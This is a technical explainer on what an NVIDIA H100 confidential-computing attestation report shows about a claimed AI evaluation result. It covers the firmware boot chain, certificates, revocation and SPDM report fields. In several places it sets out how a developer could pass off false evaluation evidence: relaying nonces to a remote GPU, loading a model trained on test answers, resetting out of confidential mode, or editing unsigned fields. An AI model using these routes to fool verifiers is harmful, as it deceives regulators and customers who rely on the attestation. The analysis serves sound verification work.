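# What an NVIDIA H100 confidential-computing attestation report actually measures

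## Remote attestation and the parts of a confidential GPU server

Remote attestation is a procedure in which one computer gives another signed evidence about its own hardware and software, so that the recipient can decide whether to trust it. It matters most in confidential computing, where a customer runs code on someone else's machine and wants to prevent the owner from reading or changing the work. The processor keeps that work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware closes off even from the machine's administrator. Attestation lets the customer check that the TEE is real. Intel and AMD built TEEs into server CPUs first. The H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use to train and run AI models, was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in 2023. An H100 in this mode can sign an attestation report,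 which contains measurements and identifying data about its own state.

Suppose an AI developer announces that model M got score S on evaluation program E, which gives a model test tasks and scores its answers, and that the test ran on H100 GPUs. The developer gives an attestation report from one of the GPUs to an outsider who did not observe the test, such as a regulator or a large customer, and the report passes every check. What does the outsider now know about E, M and S?

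Several organisations have already run evaluations much like this one. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined, which writes privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. To keep the stakes low, they used the old open model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a version with real secrets on both sides. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, on an H100 in Google's cloud.

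Those pilots mainly kept the model's weights secret from the evaluator and the prompts secret from Google. The outsider in the case above worries instead that whoever controls the computer could run a different program and send back false results, a concern that Trask and Messing's paper calls veracity. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) specifies a signed statement that should settle this by tying together the identity of the model, the audit code, the test dataset and the result. The paper's prototype produced such statements for a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it ran the audit on Amazon's CPU-based Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. The outsider's report comes from a GPU and is a different kind of document from these signed statements.

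### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated string. For example, the common formula SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A measurement is a hash, or sometimes a short raw value such as a setting, that records the state of one component at a given moment. For instance, a server's boot program can hash the operating system before starting it and store the result where the operating system cannot overwrite it.

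A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a GPU signs its report and someone on the network afterwards alters one digit of a measurement, the check fails. The checker also has to know whose key made the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, each certificate certifies the key that signed the next, starting from a root that the checker already trusts. Web browsers check a bank's site this way, and for an H100 the root belongs to NVIDIA.

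A nonce is a fresh random number that the checker sends with the request and the device includes in the data it signs. A report signed before the request cannot contain that number, so the checker can tell that the report is new. Only the person who chose the nonce gets this protection. If the developer requested the report, chose the nonce and passed the file to the outsider a month later, the outsider learns little from it about when the GPU signed.

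Even a well-chosen nonce shows only when a device signed its report, not when it took the measurements. A device may hash a component when it boots and sign that hash days later. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains this limit in terms that have become standard in the field.

The same document gives an example of how measurements build up. A program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application. Each layer has to measure the next before starting it. If the kernel never measures the application, the evidence won't include the application, however it is signed. A hash identifies software only when someone has an expected value to compare it with. Trask and colleagues therefore want software that any third party can rebuild from public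 source into an identical file. Otherwise, a user can tell that the machine is running some fixed software but not which software it is.

### Who attests and who checks

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation among several roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with expected values and issues a result, and the relying party decides what to do based on that result. *EnclaveX* (2026) applies these roles to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In that paper's account, the GPU is the attester, and the relying party can learn that it is an NVIDIA-made Hopper GPU with confidential mode on.

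In the running case, the outsider is the relying party. The verifier could be NVIDIA's online attestation service or an NVIDIA program that runs on the same server as the workload. The choice matters more here than usual. A tenant who checks a rented GPU with a program on their own virtual machine has no reason to deceive anyone. But if the developer runs that program and tells the outsider that the check passed, the outsider has only the developer's word. It would be better to give the outsider either the raw report or a verdict signed by an independent verifier.

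NVIDIA makes the device, certifies the device's key, publishes the expected values and often runs the verifier too. Google had a similar position in the Gemini pilot because it owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report increased the trust placed in the company. The write-up of the 2024 pilot calls Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services "relying parties", although in the standard terms they were verifiers.

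### The layers of the machine

A server with a confidential H100 effectively contains two computers connected by PCIe. One is the CPU with its memory, and the other is the GPU with its own memory and several small processors.

| Layer | Where it runs | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Host: operating system and hypervisor, which starts and stops virtual machines | CPU, outside the confidential VM | Cloud provider or owner of the server |
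| Confidential VM: a virtual machine with its own operating system, in memory that the host cannot read | CPU, under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Customer, often from a cloud provider's image |
| Kernel driver, which controls the GPU | CPU, inside the confidential VM | NVIDIA; whoever builds the VM image installs it |
| CUDA libraries, through which programs use the GPU for general computation | CPU, inside the confidential VM | NVIDIA |
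| Application: here E and the code that runs M | CPU, inside the confidential VM, with heavy arithmetic on the GPU's compute cores | Developer or evaluator |
| GPU firmware | Microcontrollers on the GPU | NVIDIA |
| GPU memory, which holds weights and working data | On the GPU package | Part of the H100; the application and driver fill it |

NVIDIA's kernel driver controls the GPU but runs on the CPU, inside the virtual machine. In its guide to secure AI operations, NVIDIA tells administrators not to install the GPU driver on the host. The host instead binds the GPU to a stub driver, a placeholder that keeps the host's own software away from the device, and passes the GPU through to the virtual machine. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, each GPU is assigned to a single virtual machine, though one virtual machine may have several GPUs.

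Three microcontrollers on the GPU handle most of its security functions. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out what each one does by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and comparing the results with the company's patents. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on firmware supplied by the kernel driver. That firmware then runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the device and responds to the driver. SEC2 decrypts and checks incoming data. According to the patents, it also produces the attestation report, but according to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct because the firmware is closed. The answer makes no practical difference to an outsider, since both processors are in the part of the GPU that everyone has to trust.

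The source code is public for only some of these layers. NVIDIA publishes it for one version of its kernel driver, and according to the company's driver notes, confidential computing works only with that version. The CUDA runtime and the GPU firmware are closed source.

The supplier column describes the common case of a rented machine. NVIDIA also lists an arrangement for AI labs on dedicated hosts, in which the tenant controls the host and everything that runs on it. A large developer could well be in that position, and would then control every layer of software on the CPU, including the program the outsider wants to identify.

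### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM beside it

NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing "cannot operate independently", as Gu and colleagues put it, and has to work with a confidential VM on the CPU. Software on the CPU has to load the model, send the GPU its routines and collect the results. In confidential mode the GPU puts a firewall around its protected memory and most of its control registers, but this would achieve little if the host could read the same weights in CPU memory before they were sent to the GPU.

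To run a test question, E first reads it into the confidential VM's memory. The CPU blocks the GPU from reading that memory directly, so NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the question and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary shared memory. The host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the protected part of GPU memory. The question stays unencrypted there because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory chips. The compute cores run the model, the answer returns encrypted by the same route, and E scores it.

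All this depends on secret keys, which the kernel driver and the GPU agree on at the start of a session through SPDM, an industry protocol for identifying devices and setting up encrypted channels. The driver's copy is in CPU memory, which the host could read if the driver weren't running in a confidential VM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same pairing of confidential VM and GPU on the newer B200, where a remote party checks signed evidence from the CPU together with the GPU's report.

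The disputed facts are on the CPU, inside the VM, where E chooses the test question and grades the answer, and where S is produced. The GPU does the arithmetic between those two steps.

NVIDIA designed the system to protect the VM's owner from the host's owner, but in the running case the VM's owner is the party under suspicion. Gu and colleagues note that the VM holds all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. A developer who administers the VM already has those privileges without compromising it. For example, Trask and colleagues note that if the VM accepts remote logins, an administrator can log in and change the code after the signed hash has been sent.

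### Three questions inside the word "attested"

When someone says that an evaluation ran on "attested H100s", the word may be answering any of three questions.

Remote attestation checks whether the device is genuine. A software imitation of an H100 can return any measurements, but it has no private key that NVIDIA has certified.

A real H100 may be running old firmware with a known flaw, or it may be in the wrong mode. NVIDIA provides a developer-tools mode that follows the same workflow as confidential mode but with the security protections off, so a check of the GPU's state has to cover its configuration as well as its firmware.

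The GPU's attestation report doesn't identify which program used the GPU. The same GPU, with the same firmware in the same mode, can run E, a fluid-dynamics simulation, or a copy of E with the hard questions removed.

NVIDIA describes attestation more narrowly than people tend to use the word. Its attestation pages state that GPU attestation proves the hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. On the same page, NVIDIA also promises to verify "your NVIDIA hardware and software", which readers could take to include the application. Measurements of the application have to come from elsewhere. In the general scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, they are part of a report signed with a key that traces back to the CPU's manufacturer, but in the Gemini pilot the team relied on Google's services to sign the report.

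A verifier can use the GPU attestation report to check whether the device is genuine and whether its firmware is as expected. The report does not identify the program that used the GPU, so an outsider who has only that report learns nothing about E, M or S.

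## 2023: the H100's identity key, certificates and measured boot

NVIDIA had already attempted confidential computing on a GPU in the Ampere generation, which came before the H100. Its GPUs already had a protected region of memory for films, which let the display show decoded frames but stopped other parts of the chip from copying them out. NVIDIA's engineers used the same idea to build Ampere Protected Memory. Only the SEC2 microcontroller could read data in the protected region and write it elsewhere, and it encrypted the data first. Any other engine that tried to write outside the region stopped with a fault.

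This kept data secret, but the engineers acknowledged that it did not keep code secret or stop an attacker from changing the code or the data. Tampering matters more than secrecy in the running case, because if someone changed M's weights or the routines that run it while they were on the GPU, S could be wrong even if E was the right program.

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Ampere Protected Memory on Azure in spring 2022. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) compared it with the H100. The Ampere GPU offered only partial attestation. It also worked with a virtual machine that stored its boot measurements in a virtual security module, whereas the H100 on Azure works with a full confidential VM under AMD SEV-SNP.

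NVIDIA released confidential computing on the H100 as early access in July 2023. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the white paper NVIDIA issued that month, warns that the early software might not support everything the paper describes. NVIDIA recommended that developers use only "representative data and code" with the early software until general release.

### The boot chain

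The GPU's mode cannot change while the GPU is running, so in a cloud, the host writes the setting to a memory chip on the GPU board and then resets the GPU. After the reset, GPU firmware wipes the old memory contents and keys and sets up the firewall before opening the PCIe connection. Because the host is untrusted in this design, the attestation report records the GPU's mode.

The GPU's firmware then starts in stages. *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the order as the external root of trust (if the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP and finally SEC2. The external root of trust is a separate chip that controls the board's flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite, then checks the same firmware, even on boards without the external chip.

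Once the FSP is running, the kernel driver sends it one message containing the address of the GSP's firmware in system memory, the firmware's SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and an RSA signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts the firmware if the signature is valid. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this step for nova-core, a driver in the Linux kernel. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's own driver sends a similar message. A forger could supply both a public key and a matching signature, so the FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip.

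NVIDIA calls this firmware the First Mutable Code (FMC) because it is the earliest GSP code the company can change after manufacture. The FMC checks and starts a larger program, GSP-RM, which manages the device. Both come in the driver package, so NVIDIA can update them without rewriting the board's flash memory.

The last link, to SEC2, is the least documented. Gu and colleagues state that the GSP checks and boots SEC2, but the details are hidden inside the GPU. They speculate that the GSP checks an NVIDIA signature using a public key stored in hardware. The Linux kernel documentation describes no SEC2 step on Hopper, although on Ampere SEC2 came first and loaded the GSP's firmware. The two accounts are compatible if the GSP starts SEC2 after the steps the Linux documentation covers.

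| Firmware | Where it comes from | What checks its signature |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the GPU board | External root of trust, if present, and the FSP's boot ROM |
| GSP-FMC | Kernel driver package | FSP |
| GSP-RM | Kernel driver package | GSP-FMC |
| SEC2 firmware | Not public | GSP, by a method that is not public |

In the running case, the developer controls the VM and so supplies the files in the two middle rows. The developer can choose among NVIDIA-signed releases but cannot make the GSP run custom firmware.

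### Secure boot and measured boot

The signature checks described above are called secure boot. They stop the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA did not sign, but a remote user can't learn from them which firmware ran. An old release with a known security flaw still has a valid signature. The GPU can refuse firmware that NVIDIA has revoked, but NVIDIA may never revoke many outdated releases.

Measured boot records what ran as the H100 started. The GPU hashes firmware and security settings during startup and stores the results in dedicated hardware registers. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list measured boot separately from secure boot among the H100's security features.

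Firmware can extend these registers but cannot simply overwrite them. In the usual scheme, if a register holds the value r and a new measurement m arrives, the register's next value is

r′ = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Code that starts later can add another measurement, but it cannot work out an m that would bring the register back to an earlier value. A compromised component therefore can't erase the record of how the GPU reached its current state.

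If two H100s in the same server run different GSP firmware, one released this month and the other two years ago, both can pass secure boot. Their measurements differ, so a verifier can tell them apart by comparing the measurements with NVIDIA's reference manifests, which are signed lists of expected values. With measured boot alone, the GPU would run anyone's firmware, and safety would depend entirely on someone checking the measurements afterwards.

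### Five certificates

The measurements are useful to an outsider only if a real H100 signed them. NVIDIA gives each H100 its own identity key pair during manufacture. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns the private key into fuses on the chip, keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. The outsider has to trust that NVIDIA destroyed those copies, because anyone who had one could produce valid signatures as that GPU.

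Five certificates connect NVIDIA's root to the key that signs the report.

| Certificate | What signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own key | Kernel driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | Root key | Kernel driver |
| Provisioner | Model key | Kernel driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | GPU |
| Attestation | Device identity key | GPU |

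The names of the model and provisioner certificates suggest a product line and a factory. NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement for the security chips in its network switch trays, with a shared root, an authority for the type of chip, and further authorities at the manufacturing facilities to certify each device. The H100's certificates are probably organized the same way.

The table follows the account by Gu and colleagues. The 2023 sources differ slightly on where the device identity certificate comes from. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the driver builds it from a public key stored on the GPU board, while Nertney says the verifier fetches it from the GPU or from an online NVIDIA service. This difference does not affect the security of the check, because any change to the certificate would invalidate the provisioner's signature.

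The root certificate is different because it is self-signed. If the developer modified the kernel driver to return a root certificate they had made, they could use it to sign a false model certificate, then a false provisioner certificate, and so on down to an identity certificate for a GPU that doesn't exist. Every signature in this chain would be correct.

To prevent this, the verifier discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root. It then checks the chain upward from the device identity certificate and rejects the false model certificate because NVIDIA's root key never signed it. But a developer who runs the verifier can replace its copy of the root as easily as the driver's.

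### The attestation key and the FWID

The GPU signs the report with an attestation key rather than directly with its identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP's boot ROM starts first, and the GPU loads and authenticates the FMC. It also measures certain security fuses that NVIDIA set at the factory. The GPU uses these measurements to derive the attestation key pair, and the identity key signs a certificate for the new public key.

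The measurements can't be the only input, because anyone with a copy of the firmware could compute its hash. The derivation also has to use a secret inside the chip. In outline:

attestation key = KDF(secret, H(FMC) ‖ H(fuses))

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and other data into a key. NVIDIA has not published the exact formula for the H100, but this is the general pattern of DICE, an industry scheme for tying a device's keys to its firmware.

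Nertney notes that the GPU repeats the derivation at each full chip reset. The derivation is deterministic, so a GPU with the same FMC and fuses gets the same key every time. If the driver supplies a different FMC, the key changes. An attacker who steals the attestation key from a GPU with a flawed FMC therefore cannot use it to sign as that GPU once the FMC is repaired.

The attestation certificate also contains a firmware identifier (FWID). NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that a verifier returns, includes a check that the FWID in the certificate matches the attestation report. That document does not define what the H100's FWID covers. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes two such identifiers, in successive certificates, for a related product, the BlueField-3 network processor. One is a SHA-384 hash of the hardware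 configuration and the first mutable firmware, and the other is a hash of the firmware that runs later. NVIDIA specifies that the first identifier reported by BlueField-3 should equal the one in the certificate.

The comparison is useful even when the signature is valid. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the FMC after the GPU has derived its attestation key, then use the real key to sign a report that lists a newer, repaired FMC. The signature would pass, but the certificate would still contain the FWID of the flawed version. If the attacker can't reach the identity key, they can't obtain a new certificate, and the mismatch shows that the report is false.

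An outsider who receives only a verdict may not be able to see the result of this check separately. Version 2.0 of NVIDIA's results format combines the FWID match with the validity, expiry and revocation of the whole certificate chain in one true-or-false value. Version 3.0 reports the FWID match on its own.

### Revocation

If an attacker extracted a GPU's identity key, all five certificates would still verify. NVIDIA therefore needs a way to revoke a certificate before it expires. The verifier checks for revocation using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which web browsers have also used for website certificates. It queries NVIDIA's OCSP service about the certificates in the chain, and the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each.

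An attacker on the network might try to replay a "good" answer from before the revocation. To prevent this, the verifier includes a nonce in its request, separate from the one in the attestation report, and the service has to include it in its signed answer. NVIDIA lists separate results for whether this nonce matched and whether the signature was valid. The verdict also gives the reason for any revocation. If the reason is "CERT_HOLD", which normally means a suspension that the issuer can lift, the verifier adds a warning.

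Revoking only an attestation certificate would achieve little, because the GPU makes another at its next full reset. To exclude one GPU, NVIDIA has to revoke that GPU's device identity certificate. Revoking a certificate higher in the chain would exclude every GPU below it.

OCSP can only report a problem that NVIDIA has found and acted on, and it requires a connection to NVIDIA's service. Nertney warns that a verifier on an isolated network may use stale revocation data. A month-old verdict from the developer has the same problem, since NVIDIA could have revoked the GPU's certificate in the meantime. An outsider who has the raw report and certificates can repeat the revocation check.

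### A genuine GPU in an unknown place

A valid chain with good OCSP responses shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU that NVIDIA has not revoked, and that the GPU started with particular early firmware. It does not show where the GPU is, who owns it or who was using it. The provisioner certificate may indicate which factory made the chip, but NVIDIA issues it long before the chip reaches a data centre.

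The developer could exploit this without breaking any cryptography. A program on a machine with no GPU could forward the outsider's nonce to an H100 in another country, collect the signed report and send it back. The report would be genuine and fresh, and its certificate chain would verify.

The identity certificate is still useful for telling GPUs apart. If the developer claims to have used eight H100s and supplies eight reports, the outsider can check that the reports contain eight different identities. A cloud provider could also publish a list of the GPUs in each of its data centres, and the outsider could use it to look up a GPU's location. The outsider would then have to trust the provider to keep the list accurate.

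### The processor and the algorithm behind the signature

Public sources disagree about which processor produces the report. Besides SEC2 and the FSP, already described, the developer forum thread gives a third candidate, an isolated part of the GSP's software called the attestation partition.

If researchers found a flaw in just one of these processors, an outsider could not tell from the public documents whether the flaw exposed the attestation key.

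The signature algorithm is ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method, with a 384-bit curve and the SHA-384 hash. Nertney gives the curve size for the H100's identity key. The same combination appears in an NVIDIA certificate for network-card manifests, which IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* reproduces. In the boot chain, the FSP uses RSA to check the FMC. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

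## 2023: what the signed report contains, field by field

The message that an H100 signs with its attestation key has a public format, defined in the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, which is maintained by the industry association DMTF. NVIDIA uses the SPDM 1.1 MEASUREMENTS message, which is the response to a GET_MEASUREMENTS request, as the attestation report. In practice, the file also contains the request. Google Cloud's API describes the raw H100 report as an SPDM request and response, and NVIDIA's verifier reads the nonce from the request.

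To get a report, a program in the confidential VM gives a nonce to the kernel driver, which sends the request to the GPU. The two messages have these fields:

| Message | Field | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Protocol version and message code | 2 |
| Request | Whether to sign, and which records to return | 2 |
| Request | Requester's nonce | 32 |
| Request | Which of the device's certificate chains to use | 1 |
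| Response | Protocol version, message code and two parameters | 4 |
| Response | Number of measurement records | 1 |
| Response | Total length of the records | 3 |
| Response | Measurement records | L |
| Response | GPU's own nonce | 32 |
| Response | Length of the opaque block | 2 |
| Response | Opaque block | up to 1,024 |
| Response | Signature | 96 |

The signature is 96 bytes long because an ECDSA signature on a 384-bit curve consists of two 48-byte numbers.

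One byte of the request determines which records the response contains. A value of 255 selects all of them, and a value from 1 to 254 selects one. Under SPDM, a developer could therefore obtain a correctly signed response that contains only one record. The outsider can detect this by reading the request and counting the records.

DMTF recommends that the requester choose the nonce at random, but the GPU cannot check this and signs whatever 32 bytes it receives. A SHA-256 hash is also 32 bytes long, so the developer could put the hash of E in the nonce field. The GPU's signature would then cover E's hash, but this would prove only that the requester knew the hash when making the request, not that E ran.

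The GPU adds its own nonce, so two responses should differ even if the requester sends the same nonce twice. The outsider can't use the GPU's nonce to tell whether a report is new, because they don't know its value in advance.

### The 64 measurement records

Gu and colleagues extracted reports from H100s and found 64 measurement records in each. SPDM gives every record the same structure:

| Field | Bytes | Value on an H100 |
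|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | Position in the list, counting from 1 |
| Measurement specification | 1 | 1, for DMTF's own format |
| Size of the rest of the record | 2 | 51 |
| Value type | 1 | What the record measures, and whether it is a hash |
| Value size | 2 | 48 |
| Value | 48 | SHA-384 hash |

In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, lripoll96 (2026), a Google Cloud customer, posted the output of a failed H100 check. It shows a 48-byte value, the length of a SHA-384 hash. In SPDM, every hash in a response uses the algorithm that the two sides agreed on, so the other hashes must also be 48 bytes.

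The first four fields of the record format, up to the value type, and the value size take 7 bytes. A whole record is therefore 7 + 48 = 55 bytes long, and the full set takes

L = 64 × 55 = 3,520 bytes.

This assumes all 64 values are hashes, as Gu and colleagues describe them. SPDM also allows raw values, which could be shorter. The other fixed fields in the two messages total 175 bytes, so the whole file is 3,695 bytes plus the opaque block, or at most 4,719 bytes.

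The value-type byte has two parts. One bit shows whether the value is a hash or raw data, and the other seven give a category. Version 1.1 of SPDM defines five categories:

- code in read-only memory
- firmware that the manufacturer can update
- hardware configuration, such as debug modes
- firmware configuration
- a manifest that describes the other records

Even if NVIDIA fills in this byte carefully, it gives only a broad category for the record. "Updatable firmware", for instance, could mean the code on any of the GPU's microcontrollers.

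SPDM numbers records from 1, but one of NVIDIA's checking tools numbers them from 0, according to the company's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. An error at index 9 in that tool therefore refers to the tenth record.

### The opaque block

DMTF lets the manufacturer decide what goes in the opaque block. NVIDIA uses it for identifying data, including the driver and VBIOS versions (580.126.09 and 96.00.CF.00.01 in lripoll96's output). The verifier needs both versions to find the right reference manifests, because NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS separately and publishes a manifest for each release.

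The block can contain other fields. In 2025, NVIDIA updated its verifier to read the block's version number and a flag with three possible values: SPT (a single GPU passed through to a VM), MPT (several GPUs), and PPCIE ("protected PCIe", another multi-GPU arrangement). Blocks in the older format do not have the flag. The updated verifier also reads a chip name, which GPUs report only from the Blackwell generation onward. For Hopper, the verifier fills in GH100, the name of the chip inside the H100.

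A recipient may see the same versions in two places, because Google Cloud's format has separate fields for the driver version, the VBIOS version and the GPU's identifier next to the raw report. The GPU does not sign those outer fields, so the report's signature will still verify if the developer edits the outer driver version. The recipient should therefore read the version from the report's opaque block.

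### What the signature covers

The GPU joins the request to the response, leaves out the signature field, hashes the result and signs the hash:

signature = Sign(attestation private key, H(request ‖ response without signature))

The signature covers every byte of the file except the last 96. With 64 records of 55 bytes each, that comes to 3,599 bytes plus the opaque block. It covers both nonces, all the records and the version strings, so the developer can't put the outsider's nonce into an old report without invalidating the signature.

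The signature does not cover the certificates, which are sent separately, or the earlier messages in which the driver and the GPU agreed on a protocol version and algorithms.

SPDM also lets a requester send several unsigned requests and then ask for one signature over the whole exchange. To check that signature, the verifier would need every message, in order. With one request and one response, a single file contains everything an outsider needs to check the signature.

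### Measuring, storing and reporting

NVIDIA's engineers split the work of producing the report among three kinds of component, which they call roots of trust because the GPU cannot check them independently.

The H100 has several roots of trust for measurement, each of which reads a chosen part of the GPU's state, hashes it and saves the result. The root of trust for storage is a block of hardware with 64 slots, which matches the number of records in the report. Each slot belongs to one root of trust for measurement and covers one piece of state or a group of related pieces. The root of trust for reporting is firmware that collects the stored values, builds the report and signs it with the attestation key.

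The storage hardware can stop later code from overwriting a measurement, but it cannot verify that the measurement was correct. If a root of trust for measurement has a bug and hashes the wrong registers, the GPU will still store and sign the wrong hash. A flaw in the reporting firmware is more serious, because an attacker who controlled that firmware could sign any values. The firmware identifier in the attestation certificate guards against this only if the flaw is in the early firmware that the identifier covers.

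### How a slot records more than one event

One slot can cover several related events because firmware extends it, as with the measured-boot registers described earlier. NVIDIA has not published the exact formula for the H100, but in the standard one, each new measurement is the hash of an event:

new = H(old ‖ H(event))

With SHA-384, each step turns 96 bytes into 48, so the slot stays the same size however many events it has recorded.

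Suppose a slot starts as 48 zero bytes, written R₀, and covers two steps in setting up confidential mode. Event A is "firewall on", and event B is "debug access closed". After the first step, the slot contains

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(A))

and after the second,

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B)).

If the firmware performs the steps in the opposite order, the slot ends with a different value, H(H(R₀ ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(A)). Skipping A also changes the final value. If a third event C, "debug access reopened", then extends the slot to R₃, an attacker cannot return it to R₂ by adding another event, so the trace of C remains until a reset clears the slot.

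A verifier who knows A and B can calculate R₂ and compare it with the report. But a verifier who sees an unexpected value cannot work backwards to the events that produced it, because the report contains only the final value of each slot. The value type in SPDM 1.1 also does not show whether firmware extended a slot or wrote it once. By version 1.3.3, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) had added a way to mark extended measurements and a log of the events that went into them, but the H100's report uses the older format.

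### What NVIDIA chose to measure

According to an answer in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the kernel driver loads onto it, so the "driver" records refer to that firmware, not to the driver itself.

Other measurements cover configuration. NVIDIA's engineers say they measure selected "high-value registers" to show that the GPU finished setting up confidential mode as expected. A register is a small storage location that controls or reports one aspect of the hardware, such as whether a firewall is on. The H100 has many registers. Gu and colleagues read the main register space of an H100 four bytes at a time, and with confidential mode off, about 333,000 of the 4,194,304 reads (8%) returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers it considers high-value,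 and Gu and colleagues found no public documentation of what most of the registers do.

The hardware measurements are detailed enough to change when a GPU is repaired. NVIDIA's diagnostics can repair certain Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, according to an NVIDIA advisory. Drivers before release 550.127.05 did not recognize the new values as legitimate, so attestation failed on GPUs that nobody had attacked. A report can therefore show that a GPU has lost a memory channel, but it contains nothing about the data in the remaining channels.

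The GPU also measures security events, errors and any user policies that affect its security. These measurements depend on what happened to a particular GPU and how its user set it up, so NVIDIA cannot publish one correct value in a reference manifest. Software in the confidential VM can still use them to confirm that an action it requested took place. To do the same, the outsider would need to know which actions the developer's software requested.

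### Why the report leaves out GPU memory

NVIDIA's engineers write that hashing all the registers, video memory and small internal memories would ideally give a complete picture of the GPU's state. They rejected this as impractical because there is too much state and generating expected values to compare it with would be too complex.

The second problem is probably harder. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested each have 80 GB of memory, which a GPU can read fairly quickly. But NVIDIA would have to know in advance what that memory should contain. It doesn't have the weights of a developer's private model, and the model's working data changes with every question. Even a harmless change, such as loading the same weights at a different address, would produce a new hash.

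As a result, the report has no record for the model weights in GPU memory or for compute kernels. Compute kernels are the routines that programs send to the GPU's cores, and are unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

In the running case, suppose the developer evaluates M, then loads M′, a version trained on the test answers, and requests a report each time. Unless an error or security event occurs in between, the two reports will contain the same 64 hashes and version strings, and will differ only in their nonces and signatures. The outsider cannot tell from them which model was in memory, or whether any model was loaded.

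The GPU also usually signs its report before the developer has loaded any weights. In confidential mode, CUDA programs cannot run until someone in the VM marks the GPU as ready, and NVIDIA intends users to do that only after attestation succeeds. A second report requested during the evaluation would show that the measured firmware and settings were still as expected, but it still would not cover the weights.

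### Confidential, developer-tools and off modes

The H100 has three settings for confidential computing: on, off and developer tools. Each shows up differently to someone who asks for a report.

With confidential mode on, the measured registers should have the values that NVIDIA expects, and the records should match the reference manifests.

Developer-tools mode allows performance debugging, which confidential mode blocks by switching off the GPU's performance counters. NVIDIA's engineers say the attestation report shows when developer-tools mode is on, but SPDM 1.1 has no field for a device's mode, although version 1.3.3 does. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists the mode as a possible cause of measurement mismatches, along with unsupported driver and VBIOS versions. An outsider may therefore see only that some hashes are wrong, without knowing whether developer-tools mode or an unsupported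 driver caused the mismatch.

NVIDIA's verifier should show whether the GPU's debug facilities are on, in a result called "dbgstat". In lripoll96's output, this result and the one for secure boot were both blank, which lripoll96 attributed to a known problem at NVIDIA. A command inside the VM confirmed that the GPU was in production mode, but the GPU does not sign that command's output, so the developer could alter it before passing it on.

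There is normally no report when confidential mode is off. In its guide, NVIDIA tells users who cannot retrieve a report to check that the mode is on. An outsider who requests a report and gets none might reasonably suspect that the mode was off, but a driver fault could also be the cause.

The developer could also run the evaluation with confidential mode off, then turn the mode on, reset the GPU and request a report. Because the reset clears the old state, the measurements would be the same as those of a GPU that had been in confidential mode all along. A fresh nonce would not reveal the switch, because it only shows that the GPU signed the report after the outsider asked for it.

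### Records without names

NVIDIA's reference manifests for the H100 give most records generic names such as "Measurement_1" and "Measurement_2". Outsiders can see the expected hash for an index but usually cannot tell which component or setting the hash belongs to.

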